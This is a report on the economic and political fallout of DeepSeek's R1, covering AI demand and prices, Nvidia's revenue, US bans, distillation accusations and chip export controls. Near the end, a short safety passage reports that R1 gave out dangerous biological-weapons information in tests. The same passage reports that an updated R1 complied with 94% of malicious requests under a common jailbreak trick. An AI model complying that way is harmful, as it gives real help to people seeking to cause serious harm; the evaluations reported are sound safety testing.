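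A larger test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI offered temporary discounts on two GPT-5.6 models through OpenRouter and also cut its list prices. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra, at roughly 60% off, and 13.8-fold for Luna, at roughly 90% off. The implied elasticities, about 1.9 and 1.1, are both above 1, but they too include switching from other models. About three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's rivals. Some customers who had bought directly from OpenAI may also have moved to OpenRouter. The models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. In the six days after the discounts ended, daily use was 38% higher than during them.

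### What happened to AI use and chip sales

Longer-term figures are more favourable to Nadella. Taboga estimated weekly use on OpenRouter in trillions of tokens, with a separate count for the closed models of the American companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four US companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
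| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use grew about 109-fold in eighteen months. The four companies lost share, but use of their closed models still grew almost fortyfold. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in a year, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the three months to April 2026. Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice".

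The revenue figures are strong evidence against the pessimistic case for Nvidia, which required its big customers to cut their spending, because they did not cut it. It is harder to show that efficiency caused the growth. People may use more AI because it is cheaper, or because it has become more useful and they would want more of it even if prices had not fallen. Only the first is a Jevons effect. Models improved greatly over these eighteen months, and they also began to work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use far more tokens than chatbots do.

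Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025. Prices for any given level of ability fell steeply, but customers moved to better models instead of keeping the savings. This suggests that many customers cared more about what the models could do than about paying less. It doesn't rule out a Jevons effect, because a better model for the same money is in effect a price cut.

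Both sets of figures also have limits. OpenRouter is one marketplace, and part of its growth came from developers who had previously bought AI elsewhere. Nvidia's revenue includes chips for training, and customers order chips based on how much AI they expect to sell in future years. Nobody knows how many chips they would have bought if models had stayed as inefficient as they were in 2024.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect the growth to continue. It argues that demand for reasoning models has no natural limit, because more computation keeps producing better answers, so companies will put any savings into longer reasoning. Liang told investors in 2026 that further price cuts would add little use. That is less encouraging for Nadella's theory, since it implies a price elasticity of demand well below 1 for a service that was already very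 cheap.

Nadella's word "commodity" was premature in 2025. Buyers of a true commodity choose mainly on price, but Demirer and colleagues found that closed models kept about three quarters of OpenRouter use in December 2025. Open models of similar measured ability cost around 90% less. By July 2026 the four American companies' closed models had only 23%, so price, or at least openness, had begun to matter more.

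Jevons saw the effect as a danger, because it meant Britain would exhaust its coal sooner. Rogelberg quotes a similar concern from the economic historian Albert Schram, who argued in 2023 that more efficient AI could consume more natural resources. If Nadella was right about the chips, their owners will need more electricity to run them, even though each answer takes less.

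## What did Trump and other politicians say and do?

Less than two hours after Nvidia's record fall, Donald Trump spoke about DeepSeek as mostly good news. Most other American politicians who commented saw it as a threat. By October 2026, Congress and the administration had banned DeepSeek from most of the federal government, but Trump had also agreed to let Nvidia sell China better chips than China could legally buy when R1 came out.

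### Trump at Doral

On Monday 27 January, Trump addressed House Republicans at his golf resort in Doral, near Miami, starting at 5:33 p.m. according to the official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (Trump, 2025). The transcript is twenty pages long and mostly about immigration, taxes and tariffs. Less than a page is about AI.

Trump said he had been reading about a Chinese company with a faster and much cheaper method of AI. He called that "a positive", because American companies would do the same and "you won't be spending as much and you'll get the same result, hopefully". He added that nobody really knew whether the reports were true. He then said DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", the remark that made the headlines. He was confident about the outcome because, he said, Americans "always have the ideas".

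Trump had accepted the pessimists' claim that companies would spend less, the prospect that hurt Nvidia, and he welcomed it. This fitted poorly with Stargate, the project he had announced at the White House six days earlier. The new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). If the same results cost far less, Stargate was too big, unless demand for AI grew as Altman and Nadella expected. Trump did not mention it at Doral.

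In the same speech he promised tariffs on foreign computer chips and suggested rates of 25%, 50% or even 100%. Nvidia has its most advanced chips made in Taiwan. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Meyer that the tariff plan and the drive to build data centres were "in clear tension", because a 100% tariff would make the data centres much more expensive (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*).

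House Speaker Mike Johnson was much harsher on China than Trump at a briefing at the same retreat. He said China steals American intellectual property and called its progress in AI "a serious threat to us, and to our economy", according to NTD's *Trump Says China’s DeepSeek a ‘Wake-Up Call’ for US Tech Companies* (2025). In his AI remarks, Trump mentioned China's leaders only to say that they had praised American scientists to him.

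The next day the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, accused the Biden administration of having "sat on its hands" while China developed its AI. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) pointed out that Biden had repeatedly restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them.

### The distillation allegation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist Trump had appointed to oversee AI policy, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* quotes his explanation that the student model sends the parent model millions of questions and learns to mimic its reasoning. OpenAI made the same accusation, and its terms of service forbid customers from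 building rival models this way.

Sacks gave no details of his evidence, as Fortune (2025) noted, and OpenAI would not share details of its own with the Financial Times, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Plagiarized Its Plagiarism Machine*. In their headlines, Fortune and Gizmodo also retorted that OpenAI had trained its own models on other people's work without asking.

If DeepSeek did learn from OpenAI's answers, its $6 million bought less than it seemed to, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the expensive model. But OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied having trained R1 on reasoning produced by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included text those models had written. DeepSeek may therefore have learned from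 them indirectly, but outsiders can't tell how much.

The accusations became more specific in February 2026. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed roughly 150,000 of those exchanges, about 1%, to DeepSeek. Even if these accusations are true, they concern later models and don't settle how DeepSeek built R1.

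### From a Navy warning to a federal ban

Leavitt also announced that the National Security Council was reviewing DeepSeek, though she gave no sign that the White House would act on the review (GMA Network, *US looking at China AI app DeepSeek's security implications*). The Navy moved faster, telling its members on 28 January not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity" (TechNode, *US investigates DeepSeek over national security concerns*, 2025). The House of Representatives barred the app from its own computers, phones and tablets the same week. Australia, Taiwan and several American states, including New York, Tennessee and Virginia, soon blocked it on government devices.

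In early February, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Darin LaHood proposed the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in Congress, modelling it on the existing ban on TikTok. PolicySoup's page tracking the bill shows that it has not moved beyond the committee that first received it.

Most of its proposals became policy through other measures. The annual defence act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, High-Flyer or any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The ban also covers contractors, though the defence secretary can waive it case by case for purposes such as research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Another section of the act, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, bans DeepSeek from the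 intelligence agencies' systems.

Civilian agencies followed in 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security issued an order in late July and made it public on 19 October. KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party service that uses its models. The department feared that sensitive data would reach the Chinese government and that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that Beijing was displeased.

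The data argument is strong for DeepSeek's own app, which stores users' information in China, but much weaker for a copy of the model that an American company runs on its own servers. For such a copy, the department has to rely on the possibility that the model has hidden flaws. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, presented the order alongside American companies' complaints about distillation, but the department's published reasons concerned security.

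John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the order but wanted a broader ban. His No Adversarial AI Act would ban models from every "foreign adversary" on federal systems, but it had not passed as of October 2026 (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

### What the House committee found

Moolenaar's committee had published its own investigation on 16 April 2025. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), members of both parties made four findings:

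- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government classes as a Chinese military company.
- It covertly alters its answers to suit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
- It is "highly likely" to have used unlawful distillation.
- It appears to run on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that China can no longer buy without a licence.

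The committee also called DeepSeek's ties to Chinese government interests "significant". According to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025), the committee based this on corporate filings and described links between Liang's two companies, state-linked hardware distributors and the research institute Zhejiang Lab.

The committee's first two findings were the best supported, since DeepSeek discloses where it stores data in its privacy policy and anyone can ask the chatbot about Tiananmen Square. The last two were more tentative. The finding on chips is easy to misread, because a chip that is restricted now may have been legal when DeepSeek bought it. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's computing was "fully export control compliant". The committee wrote to Nvidia to demand its sales records.

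### Had export controls failed?

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 to slow its progress in AI. When a Chinese company nearly matched OpenAI, critics concluded that the policy had failed or even backfired. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that by limiting China's access to chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation" (quoted in Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied in the same article that even if good models need fewer chips, a company with more of them can still run more experiments and let its models work longer on each question.

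Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed defence of the controls that same week in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He first denied that V3 was a surprise. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less. He judged V3 weaker than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was about a fifth of it, less than the eightfold saving expected from the trend.

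These are a competitor's own estimates, and the comparison with Llama, which cost thirty times as much as V3, looks far more flattering to DeepSeek. But Amodei did not need V3 to be ordinary for his main argument, which went as follows:

1. Companies put every gain in efficiency into training better models and do not cut their spending.
2. AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything will therefore still need millions of chips. He expected it in 2026 or 2027.
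3. American companies will have those chips. China will have them only if it can import them, because its own are not good enough.
4. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, roughly what DeepSeek reportedly had, but not a hundred billion.
5. Well-enforced controls therefore decide whether China has such AI at the same time as the United States. If it does, he feared it could take the lead militarily.

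Amodei argued that R1 was a poor test of the export controls, which were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips included H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023, and H20s, which were still legal but which he wanted banned. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and would need another year or two to have a significant effect.

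Zhang and Amodei can both be right, because they were addressing different questions. Zhang was explaining why DeepSeek's engineers became so efficient. Her explanation has support in DeepSeek's V3 paper, which describes how they worked around the H800's slow connections between chips. Amodei was asking whether they would have done even better with more chips. Liang himself named the chip ban as his company's main problem.

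Amodei's prediction about timing has held up less well. He expected the period when several companies could build good reasoning models to end quickly as training costs rose, but eighteen months later Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world. His claim about millions of chips is harder to judge, because K3's success doesn't show what China could have built with unrestricted access to them.

### Chip policy after R1

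Two days after the crash, Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the White House asking it to consider controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing rules. They cited DeepSeek's use of Nvidia's chips, and also asked for a ban on government purchases of Chinese AI and tighter checks on shipments through countries such as Singapore (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

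In April, lawmakers got the H20 restriction they had sought when the administration began requiring licences for sales to China, which could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion (NYU, *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*). Nvidia disclosed this the day before the House Select Committee published its report. Lawmakers had tied the H20 to DeepSeek, and the administration may have had DeepSeek in mind, but the reason officials gave Nvidia was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

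The administration then loosened its controls on chip exports. In May 2025 it scrapped Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have capped chip exports to most countries to stop China from buying through them. Trager had expected Trump to keep the rule as a bargaining tool. In July the administration allowed H20 sales to China again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked that decision to a trade deal over rare-earth minerals and said he wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Trade and competition with Huawei explain these decisions better than DeepSeek does.

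DeepSeek still stood to benefit. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase of Nvidia H200 chips. By then, the Chinese government was also limiting what its companies could buy from Nvidia.

### How Beijing treated Liang

Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out, a week before the crash, so Li's officials must have noticed him for his earlier work. He received a greater honour on 17 February 2025, when he joined Alibaba's Jack Ma and Huawei's Ren Zhengfei at President Xi Jinping's meeting with leading private entrepreneurs. By then, local governments across China were rushing to install DeepSeek's models.

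The Chinese government's favour also brought closer control of the company. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek staff could no longer travel abroad freely. In August the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, but that persistent technical failures had forced it to return to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is accurate, American export controls were still holding DeepSeek back seven months after R1 seemed to show that they didn't work.

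### Where safety came in

After R1, American politicians said a lot about security (espionage, data and military power) but much less about preventing AI from causing serious harm. Sacks used R1 to argue against safety rules. Trump had just revoked Biden's order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Sacks claimed that such rules had held American companies back while China imposed none. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations of its own.

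Amodei told Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, that R1 had done worse than almost any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether models would give out dangerous information about biological weapons. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that an updated R1 had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Lutnick presented the evaluation mainly as evidence that American AI was ahead.

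In November 2026, Trump was still weighing AI safety against the race with China. Reuters quoted him early that month as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't put the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI had "bad elements" that required care, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".
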